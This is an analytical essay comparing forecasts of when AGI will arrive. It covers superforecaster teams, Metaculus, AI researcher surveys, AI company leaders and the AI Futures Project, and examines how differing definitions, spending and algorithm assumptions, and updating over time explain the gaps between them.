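Superforecaster teams have given both earlier and later dates than other groups. In 2022 and 2023, Samotsvety expected AGI sooner than AI researchers did, while the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament superforecasters mostly expected it later. In 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates are close to those of AI company leaders, the Metaculus median is late 2030, and the median for LEAP's superforecasters is about 2055. Different definitions explain much of the apparent gap between Good Judgment's panel and AI researchers, but very little of the gap between Samotsvety and the tournament superforecasters, or between LEAP's superforecasters and the company leaders.

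### What the other groups forecast

Metaculus runs two widely quoted questions about AGI. To count under the more demanding one, an AI has to meet four conditions, which Longterm Wiki lists:

- It passes a difficult Turing test.
- It can assemble a complicated model car, or something equivalent.
- It answers exam questions in many subjects, averaging at least 90% and scoring at least 75% in each.
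- It solves at least 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt.

In mid-2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus had a median date of November 2030. They gave a 25% chance that AI would meet the conditions by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The other question, on "weakly general" AI, has easier conditions, and its median was September 2027. A Decoder article, probably from 2023, reported a median of January 2026 for that question.

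80,000 Hours considers the four conditions both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other AI, so the model car requirement could delay the date until long after AI can do office work. But none of the conditions tests long projects or original scientific ideas, so an AI could meet all four and still fail at most remote jobs.

Another Metaculus forecast suggests that the model car requirement pushes the general AI date back. Its median for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence is 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Adding medians is a rough method, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. But the order would make sense if many forecasters expect AI to excel at thinking while it still struggles to handle small parts.

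The main surveys of AI researchers are those Katja Grace led for the research group AI Impacts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. About 700 people took part in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Some participants forecast when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task unaided, and better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

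These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours points out, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. But the researchers' dates for the two are 69 years apart. They also gave a 25% chance of AI that could do every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance by 2033 of AI that could do an AI researcher's job, even though "every task" includes the tasks in that job.

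AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. According to Todd, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in the month the survey results came out. The 2054 date doesn't necessarily mean that these researchers expected AI to beat people at every task only in 2054 or later, because the 2023 answers show that researchers' dates for AGI aren't reliably as late as their dates for parts of it.

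AI company leaders give much earlier dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" (Gizmodo, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). Elon Musk had predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In October 2025 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman was aiming for a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the overall range for human-level AI as 2026 to 2029.

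AI company leaders have an interest in exciting investors, but Anthropic's staff also expect fast progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Employees see unreleased models, which is a reason to take their views seriously, but they may have joined the company because they already expected rapid progress.

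### The forecasts side by side

| Group | Date made | Forecasters | What they forecast | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2022 to 2023** | | | | |
| AI researchers | 2022 | About 700 | AI better and cheaper than people at every task | Median 2060 |
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | 11 | AI as transformative as a cheap substitute for all human labour | 32% within 20 years, 73% by 2100 |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | About 30 | AI that passes four tests, including an adversarial Turing test | Median 2060 |
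| XPT superforecasters | After the tournament | 78 | AGI as the Future Fund defined it | 13% by 2070 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | 8 | AI that passes an adversarial Turing test | 31% by 2030, median between 2038 and 2043 depending on the method |
| Metaculus | Probably 2023 | – | Weakly general AI | Median January 2026 |
| Good Judgment's panel | May 2023 | Up to 33 | AI that does any human's job for $25 an hour or less | 40% by 2070, 60% by 2100 |
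| AI researchers | October 2023 | 1,714 | AI better and cheaper than people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Fewer than 1,714 | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | Median 2116 |
| **December 2024 to 2026** | | | | |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Over 1,000 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median about 2054 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | 1 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
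| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | By April 2025 | 3 | AGI, without a shared definition | Within five years |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | About 60 | AI on sale that outperforms professionals at non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | 80% by 2100, median about 2055 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | About 200 or more | Same | 80% by 2100, median 2057 or 2058 |
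| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | About 1,800 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | About 1,900 | AI that meets four conditions, including robotics | Median November 2030 |
| Anthropic staff | Published October 2026 | – | AI able to do at least 80% of their own current work | More than half expect it by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | The update's authors | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, without a deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

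The LEAP medians in the table are unconditional, so they are later than the panel's published dates of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

### Passing a test

Samotsvety and Metaculus have the most similar definitions of AGI, because Samotsvety adapted its adversarial Turing test from a Metaculus question. The four-part Metaculus question also includes a difficult Turing test but adds three more conditions, so its date should, if anything, be later. According to 80,000 Hours, Samotsvety gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2029, and in January 2025 Metaculus gave it the same chance by 2027. These dates are close, considering that the Metaculus forecasters had two more years of evidence. The current Metaculus median is roughly eight to twelve years earlier than Samotsvety's, but Samotsvety has not updated its forecast since January 2023, so the gap is weak evidence of whether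 the two would disagree today.

The XPT superforecasters are the outlier. Their 25% date was 2047 or 2048, nearly two decades after Samotsvety's, although the two groups answered within about three months of each other. The definitions are similar here too. Both groups required an adversarial Turing test, and the XPT added written questions, programming problems and an Atari game. (80,000 Hours lists the XPT under the Metaculus definition, but the XPT had the game in place of the model car.) To match people who can consult experts, an AI would already need most of the knowledge that the written questions test. The definitions could explain the gap only if AI passed the Turing test and then took almost twenty more years to manage interview-level programming or *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the two groups really did disagree about timelines.

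The XPT median also matches the one from the 2022 survey of AI researchers, as both are 2060. This isn't agreement either, because the researchers expected AI to beat people at every task by then, while the superforecasters expected it to pass four tests.

### Doing every job

Linear interpolation between the Good Judgment panel's published figures gives a 50% chance of AGI by about 2085. That is 38 years later than the AI researchers' date for every task (2047), but 31 years earlier than their date for every occupation (2116). Superforecasters can therefore seem much more or much less cautious than AI researchers, depending on which of the two dates is quoted.

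The panel had to forecast AI that could do any human's *job*, which sounds more like the question about occupations. The cost conditions also differ: "more cheaply than human workers" is stricter than a limit of $25 an hour for a cleaner who earns $15, but looser for a surgeon. Neither version is clearly harder overall.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, avoids choosing between the two questions by pooling the answers and giving each question equal weight. On this analysis, the median researcher in the 2023 survey thought it 20% likely by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103, that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible. Straight lines between the published figures allow a rough comparison:

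| By | Good Judgment's panel | AI researchers, both questions pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 2048 | About 17% | 20% |
| 2070 | 40% | About 44% |
| 2100 | 60% | About 77% |

The panel's and the researchers' forecasts are almost the same up to 2070. They differ at the end of the century, when the panel was more open to the possibility that AGI never comes. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers forecast when automation would be feasible, while the panel forecast when a program that could do the work would exist. Weighting the questions equally is also a judgment call, and giving more weight to the occupations question would make the researchers the more cautious group for most of the century.

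The XPT superforecasters' forecast is still unusually low. In their survey, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, less than a third of what either Good Judgment's panel or the pooled researchers gave, even though they used the Future Fund's full definition, which is broader than the panel's. Samotsvety is an outlier in the other direction. Under the same definition, it gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years, about double what the panel and the researchers gave for the 2040s.

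### Outperforming people at cognitive work

The 2026 forecasts are even further apart. Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance that AI would meet their four conditions by October 2036. LEAP's experts gave their version of AGI only a 20% chance by 2039. Different definitions could explain much of this, because the Metaculus conditions are mostly exams, while LEAP requires AI to outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation. In 2022 the XPT superforecasters expected AI to pass their four tests about 17 years before Bostrom would call any system AGI. The Metaculus median and that of LEAP's superforecasters are about 24 years apart. If superforecasters still expect 17 years between AI passing the tests and being recognised as AGI, definitions account for about two thirds of that gap.

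The same explanation does not work for the AI Futures Project, which gives an earlier date than LEAP for a milestone that is harder in one respect. Its AI has to match the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while LEAP's has to beat only the 90th percentile of professionals. LEAP also sets conditions on cost and release, but if AI matched top experts in 2027, it would have to remain unaffordable or unreleased for more than 25 years to fit LEAP's medians. Ordinary commercial delays would not last that long. A ban might, and the AI Futures Project's forecast excludes deliberate slowdowns.

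The timing of the forecasts also matters, because LEAP's panellists answered about six months before the AI Futures Project saw METR's findings on Anthropic. The spring forecasts allow a fairer comparison, since both groups then predicted METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks in 2028. In April, Kokotajlo forecast an Automated Coder in mid-2028 and guessed that it would need a time horizon of a full working year, or roughly 2,000 hours. He therefore expected AI to handle tasks 250 times as long as the superforecasters did, on the same measure and in nearly the same month. Even Lifland, who was more cautious, expected an Automated Coder by mid-2030.

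The company leaders' dates are harder to compare with the teams' because the leaders rarely say what would count as their forecasts coming true. Amodei's "almost all humans at almost all things" is at least as broad as LEAP's definition and, taken literally, includes physical work, which LEAP leaves out. His date is still almost three decades earlier than the median of LEAP's superforecasters, so wording can't explain the difference. Altman's AI researcher is a narrower target, closer to the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher than to AGI. Anthropic staff's forecasts are narrower still because they concern the respondents' own jobs. Someone could expect AI to do 80% of an Anthropic engineer's work by 2030 and still accept LEAP's date for AI outperforming professionals in every office occupation.

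AI researchers and LEAP's experts also answered similar questions about mathematics. According to Wladawsky-Berger, a quarter of the experts in LEAP's first surveys gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. A researcher who gives a 50% chance by 2054 might well give 30% by 2040. The typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey therefore seems to have resembled LEAP's more sceptical members, although LEAP's condition was easier to meet because it also counted AI that only helped.

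### How reviews have treated elite teams

Reviewers of AGI forecasts have to decide how much weight to give a small team with an excellent record compared with thousands of researchers. Epoch treated Samotsvety as a separate source and asked the team for the January 2023 forecast for its review of AI timelines.

80,000 Hours reviews forecasts from five sources. Two are groups of superforecasters, the XPT's and Samotsvety, and the others are company leaders, AI researchers and Metaculus. It says Samotsvety has an extremely good forecasting record and knows more about AI than the XPT superforecasters, but thinks its members are more likely to have been selected for believing that AI is important. It criticizes the XPT forecasts because they were made before ChatGPT and included predictions about training compute that had already proved wrong by the time of the review. It also warns that both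 groups' skill at forecasting current events over short periods may not extend to something distant and radically new.

Among the other groups, company leaders see the next generation of models first but have reasons to exaggerate, and researchers understand the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting. The review's author, Benjamin Todd, gives some weight to every group and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts think it will take much longer. He doesn't publish a formula for the weights and prefers to reason directly from the drivers of AI progress. He argues that if 30% of experts said an aeroplane would explode, nobody should board it just because the other 70% disagreed. This is a good reason to prepare for early AGI, but it doesn't show whether the right figure is 30% or 5%, and a forecaster's record should matter when deciding that.

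In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues sort forecasts by method into expert surveys, crowd forecasting and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolations of trends, with no separate category for elite teams. They cite research on superforecasters in support of crowd forecasting, because it showed that pooled forecasts from skilled generalists can match or exceed those of experts. Among the limitations, they list the XPT, in which superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of discussion. They take this as a sign that short-term forecasting skill may not carry over to transformative events.

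That inference is weak, because a lasting disagreement shows that at least one side is wrong but not which one, and the experts had no record of forecasting AGI either. Still, the low profile of elite teams fits the review's purpose. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, rather than to settle on a best estimate of the date. Such scenarios need to be plausible and consequential, and the Brier scores of the people who proposed them matter less.

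FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) takes a third approach and compares individuals. It covers people who have published at least two precise forecasts using roughly the same definition, which is that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The list includes Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community, and the author thinks the people on it have the best records. The definition stays nearly constant, although the author admits the match is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The selection favours people who think about AGI constantly and leaves out the generalists whose forecasts differ most from theirs.

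## Why did generalist superforecasters put AGI later than AI researchers did?

In 2022, the XPT's generalist superforecasters put AGI later in large part because they expected spending on AI to grow only modestly and doubted that capable AI would transform the economy soon after it existed. There is less evidence that they put it later because they hadn't studied the subject. Some of the experts who disagreed with them came from groups that already took AI very seriously. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than its experts, although both groups' dates were still decades later than those of AI company leaders.

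### Where the gap appears

Not every comparison shows a gap. Good Judgment's panel and the academics surveyed in 2023 gave AGI nearly the same chance up to 2070. The gap is clearest in the XPT, where superforecasters and experts answered the same questions at the same time. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of "advanced AI" that passes four tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
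| Chance that Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 21% | 46% | 46% |
| AGI by 2070 (survey after the tournament) | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in one year by 2070 (same survey) | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |

"All experts" includes people who study existential risk in general and specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons. The AI experts gave the same date for advanced AI as the experts overall, and a slightly lower chance of AGI by 2070. If knowing about AI led people to expect it sooner, the AI experts should have given the earliest dates. This is weak evidence, because only nine AI experts gave a date and five answered the Bostrom question.

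### What the XPT teams wrote

Each XPT team summarized its members' arguments. One team traced its disagreement to how far back people looked. Members who forecast early dates extrapolated from the impressive models of the past year or two. The others pointed out that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that optimistic predictions had failed throughout that time. Two teams thought past predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil had been too bold, though another suggested deferring somewhat to him. Two teams suspected that Metaculus forecasts were too optimistic about technology.

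Many superforecasters also doubted that larger versions of existing systems would be enough to reach AGI. They expected it to need at least one scientific breakthrough, and the timing of breakthroughs is hard to forecast. One team compared AGI to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the work. Another noted that AI had done best where there was plenty of data, but most human behaviour has never been recorded digitally.

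These arguments rely on base rates and on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, but base rates don't always favour late dates. Most members of one team started from the finding that the computing power needed to train an image classifier had halved about every 16 months, and extended that pace to 2030. Another team thought such fast improvement would probably fall back towards the average. Both teams used history, but they disagreed about whether to expect a trend to continue or fade.

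A few arguments were about the question's wording rather than AI. One team suggested that researchers might lose interest in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game in one of the four tests, and never test a system that could pass all four. A forecaster could therefore give a later date without doubting AI itself. But the experts faced the same wording, so it doesn't explain why the superforecasters gave later dates.

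Discussion brought the superforecasters' views closer together. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of their dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. The superforecasters may have persuaded each other with good arguments, or drifted towards the majority view. Either way, their agreement on a late date came partly from working together, so it is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

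### How slow trends add up to decades

The written arguments don't show how much each doubt mattered. A calculation by Hadshar does this for two of them. In May 2023, Epoch published a model that estimates how much computation would be enough to train transformative AI and projects when a developer could afford it. It counts better algorithms as extra computation, as the AI Futures Project's model does. Hadshar replaced three of the Epoch model's inputs with forecasts from the XPT:

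| | Epoch's defaults | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, in orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| **Resulting median date for transformative AI** | **2036** | **2065** | **2052** |

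An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so progress of 0.2 a year means that the same chips achieve about 1.6 times as much each year. The superforecasters' ranges for algorithms and for spending growth both end below the point where Epoch's begin. (Another table in Hadshar's post gives Epoch's range for algorithms as 0.35 to 0.75, which would make the difference larger.)

A simplified calculation shows how these differences lead to a delay of decades. It uses the middle of each range and, in every case, an assumed gain of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year from cheaper chips. With Epoch's inputs, effective computation then grows by 0.734 orders of magnitude a year. To match Epoch's date, the calculation sets the growth needed for transformative AI at about 9.5 orders of magnitude, which is 13 years of growth at that rate from 2023.

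| Inputs | Algorithms | Spending | Chips | Total a year | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's | 0.430 | 0.204 | 0.100 | 0.734 | 2036 |
| Superforecasters' spending only | 0.430 | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.566 | 2040 |
| Superforecasters' algorithms only | 0.145 | 0.204 | 0.100 | 0.449 | 2044 |
| Superforecasters' spending and algorithms | 0.145 | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.281 | 2057 |

Slow spending alone delays the date by four years and slow algorithms alone by eight, but together they delay it by 21. The waiting time is the distance divided by the total rate of growth, so losing one source of growth adds a much longer delay when the others are already weak. The full model uses ranges instead of midpoints and gives a delay of 29 years. In that model, Hadshar found that spending growth mattered most, closely followed by algorithms, so the simplified version does not reliably show which of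 the two matters more.

The comparison with Epoch is a little unfair to the superforecasters because Epoch used research that came out after they had finished, which was by October 2022. The XPT question about algorithms also concerned image classification, an older and narrower task than those modern language models perform. The XPT experts are a better comparison, since they answered the same questions at the same time. Like the superforecasters, they expected spending to grow slowly. Their forecasts differed less from the superforecasters' than Epoch's did, but using them still moved the model's date 13 years earlier, close to the 14-year gap between the two groups' own dates for advanced AI.

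Spending is also the main difference between the superforecasters' inputs and Ajeya Cotra's in an older model she built. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double every 2.5 years, whereas the superforecasters' forecasts imply 8.4 years. Using the superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model moves the median date for transformative AI from 2050, her original estimate, to about 2090, even though they expected faster algorithmic progress than she did.

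Many XPT forecasters estimated what the largest training run cost at the time and multiplied it by a modest factor. Their teams noted that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that good training data was running short. Cotra instead based her estimate on what companies could afford to spend if they thought a transformative system was within reach. The forecasters' approach works if habits and budgets change slowly, but it doesn't account for the possibility that investors will spend far more after one successful product.

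Growth turned out to be much faster. Epoch estimated that the largest training run had already cost $60 million by 2023, above the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* puts almost no weight on the XPT's spending forecasts because those for 2024 and 2030 looked so wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 review by John Crox, who found, using Epoch's data, that available computation was growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms were making it 3 times as effective each year, for a combined 10.7-fold a year. The algorithmic improvement is 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, more than twice the top of the superforecasters' range. When Crox put the newer numbers into an updated version of Cotra's model, it predicted AGI in 2030.

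### The doubts that remain

Superforecasters expected slower progress in the inputs to Epoch's model, but this explains only part of their scepticism. With their inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. The gap was proportionally smaller for experts, whose inputs gave 65% and whose direct answer was 16%.

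Definitions account for some of this difference. Epoch's model predicts when AI will match people at some transformative task, while the survey asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. Such AI would lead to that growth only if companies adopted it, governments allowed it, and nothing else held growth back. Some forecasters also rejected the model's premise that enough computation would produce such AI. The published figures don't separate doubts about the technology from doubts about its adoption.

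A follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute provides better evidence on that point. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and it ran in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of 11 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers) by 2100. The "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The "concerned" were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

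For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in pairs. They tried to summarize each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. Their median forecasts were:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
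| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Such AI exists by 2100 but isn't widely deployed | 20% | 4% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in one year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups thought powerful AI very likely this century, so the sceptics didn't think it impossible, though the groups could still have disagreed about the decade. They disagreed far more about what would follow. Even the sceptic most optimistic about economic growth gave it a lower chance than the most doubtful member of the concerned group. Sceptics argued that people would still have to do a "long tail" of important tasks, and that robots would lag behind software. They also thought it five times as likely as the concerned group did that powerful AI would exist without being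 widely deployed, because of its cost, a collective decision to hold it back, or some other reason.

These answers support the explanation based on cost, regulation and adoption, but only for forecasts that depend on those things. A forecaster who doubts that AI will spread quickly has good reason to give a late date for explosive economic growth. But that doubt doesn't explain why XPT superforecasters also gave later dates than experts for AI passing a Turing test.

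The groups hardly changed their forecasts. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but three of them credited the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release rather than the sceptics' arguments. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

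Rosenberg and colleagues found deeper differences in how people reasoned. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave more weight to such arguments, and to the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, had often driven others extinct. Both groups relied on history here too, but they considered different cases relevant.

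The study was about risk, so it may understate how much near-term expectations matter for AGI dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster benchmark gains than people who expected it later. But some people forecast late dates because they think high benchmark scores are weak evidence of progress towards human-level AI, so two forecasters who agree about next year's scores can still disagree by decades about AGI.

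### Had the superforecasters studied AI enough?

After the XPT, critics suggested that superforecasters had not engaged enough with the case for advanced AI. The adversarial collaboration partly tested this. Its median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, but the sceptics remained unconvinced.

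Forecasters who had studied the arguments about AI may still have had little experience using AI systems, and no study here measured how much they had used them. The XPT's timing matters because it ended a month before ChatGPT's release. But the survey in which superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so many of them could have tried ChatGPT before they answered. The published results don't show who had.

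The way participants were selected for these studies also makes the effect of knowledge hard to isolate. In *Conditional Trees*, the institute's McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used experts who were highly concerned about AI and superforecasters who were relatively sceptical. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell whether differences between the groups came from opinions about risk, forecasting ability, professional training or something else. The adversarial collaboration has the same limitation.

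Selection may also explain part of the XPT gap. About two thirds of the experts who answered its questions on spending and algorithms specialized in AI or in existential risk generally. People rarely choose to study existential risk if they think it is negligible, and those who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to study it. Their choice of career doesn't show whether their dates were too early or whether the people with the best reasons for concern had gone into the field.

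Selection is a weaker explanation for the academics in the AI Impacts surveys, who qualified by publishing at leading AI venues rather than by working on risk. Researchers might still overrate their field, but their dates don't look like hype. Their 2023 forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116, which is later than the AGI date implied by a straight line through the Good Judgment panel's figures.

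### Why the order reversed in 2026

By August 2025 the two groups were already close on at least one question about AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked how likely a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective computation would be if AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The median expert said 20.5% and the median superforecaster said 18%. Both groups thought that success on day-long tasks would give them little new information, since many already expected it by 2027.

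At the end of 2025, experts still expected slightly more progress than superforecasters did. In LEAP's fourth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts forecast 92 gigawatts of large data centres by the end of 2030 and superforecasters forecast 86, though that difference could easily be chance. Experts also expected three companies with at most five employees to be worth $10 billion each by 2032, while superforecasters expected this by 2033.

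The first sign of a change came in the fifth wave, published in February 2026, when superforecasters gave the earliest date of any group, 2028, for AI to beat top human forecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary gave a misleading picture of the full results. In the eighth wave, that spring, superforecasters put AGI three years earlier than experts did and eight-hour software tasks two years earlier.

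Superforecasters had changed their minds faster. In both the first and eighth waves, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
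|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

The same people answered both times, so the change can't be due to new panellists. The superforecasters updated faster and halved their distance from the experts on this question in about nine months, but their forecasts were still lower.

The choice of experts matters more when comparing LEAP with the XPT. More than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists, while existential-risk researchers were prominent in the XPT. A panel with more existential-risk researchers might still give earlier dates than superforecasters do. But LEAP's experts generally predicted faster progress than its superforecasters in 2025, so a different kind of expert can't be the main reason the order changed within LEAP.

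Question wording probably contributed to the reversal. LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and may cost up to five times as much as human labour, which removes two of the reasons sceptics gave for slow change. The time-horizon question was narrower still, covering only software tasks. Superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts on these two questions about what AI can do, but remained slightly more cautious about its effect on society. The condition that AGI arrives before 2100 can't explain the reversal, because both groups gave it an 80% chance.

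Faster updating is therefore the best-supported reason the old gap disappeared, and the focus on ability rather than impact may have reversed the order. The reversal deserves less weight because gaps of two or three years could easily be due to chance.

### The gap with AI companies

Company leaders forecast AGI decades earlier than either group. Working in the industry doesn't seem to be enough to make someone expect AGI that early, because the forecasts of LEAP's industry members did not differ systematically from those of its other experts in the first waves. But few of those members work at the leading companies, and Anthropic's staff, like the company leaders, expect very rapid progress.

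AI company leaders have an interest in exciting investors, and a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also says that their predicted dates keep moving later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said on a podcast that something much like AGI was two or three years away. About 20 months later, according to the commenter, his estimate was still two or three years. This is a reason to discount Amodei's dates, but it doesn't show that he was insincere, since forecasters without a company to promote also revise their dates.

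Commercial incentives can't fully explain the early forecasts, because the AI Futures Project has no AI model to sell and its dates are about as early as those of AI company leaders. Surveying superforecasters who had the same access to unreleased models as company staff would help show how much insiders' early dates come from better information and how much from prior belief.

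## How did the teams change their forecasts as AI improved?

Samotsvety and Good Judgment's panel both roughly doubled their odds of advanced AI between September 2022 and spring 2023. Progress in AI explains only part of these increases, because Samotsvety also changed its definition and Good Judgment added people. LEAP's superforecasters expected more impact from AI in spring 2026 than they had nine months earlier. Many other forecasters with good records moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

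### Why a forecast moves

In the winter of 2022–23, the XPT's superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave it about 40% by 2047. The second question used a different definition of AGI and went to a different sample of superforecasters, so nobody can say how much of the difference is a change of opinion.

Forecasts also change simply because time passes. In 2022, a forecaster who thinks AGI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year has a median date of 2045. If AGI has not arrived by 2026 and the forecaster still thinks the yearly chance is 3%, the median date is 2049.

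The probability of AGI by a fixed year should also change as time passes without AGI. The Samotsvety members who answered Yagudin and colleagues in January 2023 put AGI at roughly 10% by 2026 and 31% by 2030. If 2026 ends without AGI, a member who has learned nothing else since 2023 should lower the 2030 forecast to (31 − 10)/90, or 23%. The divisor is the 90% chance that AGI would not have arrived by the end of 2026. A member who still says 31% has become more confident that AGI is near.

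The cleanest way to measure a change of opinion is to ask the same people the same question about the same year, then allow for the time that has passed. Changes are easiest to compare in odds, because a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting point. Evidence that doubles the odds moves a forecaster from 32% to 48%, or from 67.5% to 81%, which are very nearly the changes that Samotsvety and Good Judgment published.

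### Samotsvety, September 2022 to January 2023

Samotsvety raised its forecast from a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042 to about 50% by a similar date, which multiplies the odds by about 2.1. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the four months between the two forecasts, so the change may have been a reaction to it.

The group's membership changed little. Eleven people forecast in September and eight in January, and the names in the two posts suggest that at least six of the eight took part both times. In September, Samotsvety reported a range of 10–70% for AGI within 20 years, but the most cautious member in January gave 23% by 2030 and 44% by 2050, which implies about 36% by late 2042. Whoever said 10% had left, changed their mind or found the new definition much easier to meet. That answer did not lower the group's September figure by much, because the group had dropped the highest and lowest answers.

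The change in definition matters more. In September Samotsvety defined AGI as an economic transformation, and in January as passing an adversarial Turing test. The January forecast reached a 32% chance of AGI in about 2031, some 12 years earlier than the September forecast did. For the definition to explain the whole change, members would have had to expect about 12 years between AI passing the test and AI transforming the economy. They may have, since the XPT's superforecasters had just implied a gap of 17 years between two similar milestones. But Samotsvety told its members to read the test "in spirit", which probably shortened the gap, so the new definition is unlikely to explain the whole change.

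Yagudin and colleagues attributed the rise to further thought, less reliance on simple priors such as Laplace's rule, and experience with new AI systems. Members had considered, among other things, how much to worry that they were mostly hearing arguments from one side. They had also seen the applications others were building on the latest systems, and Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI.

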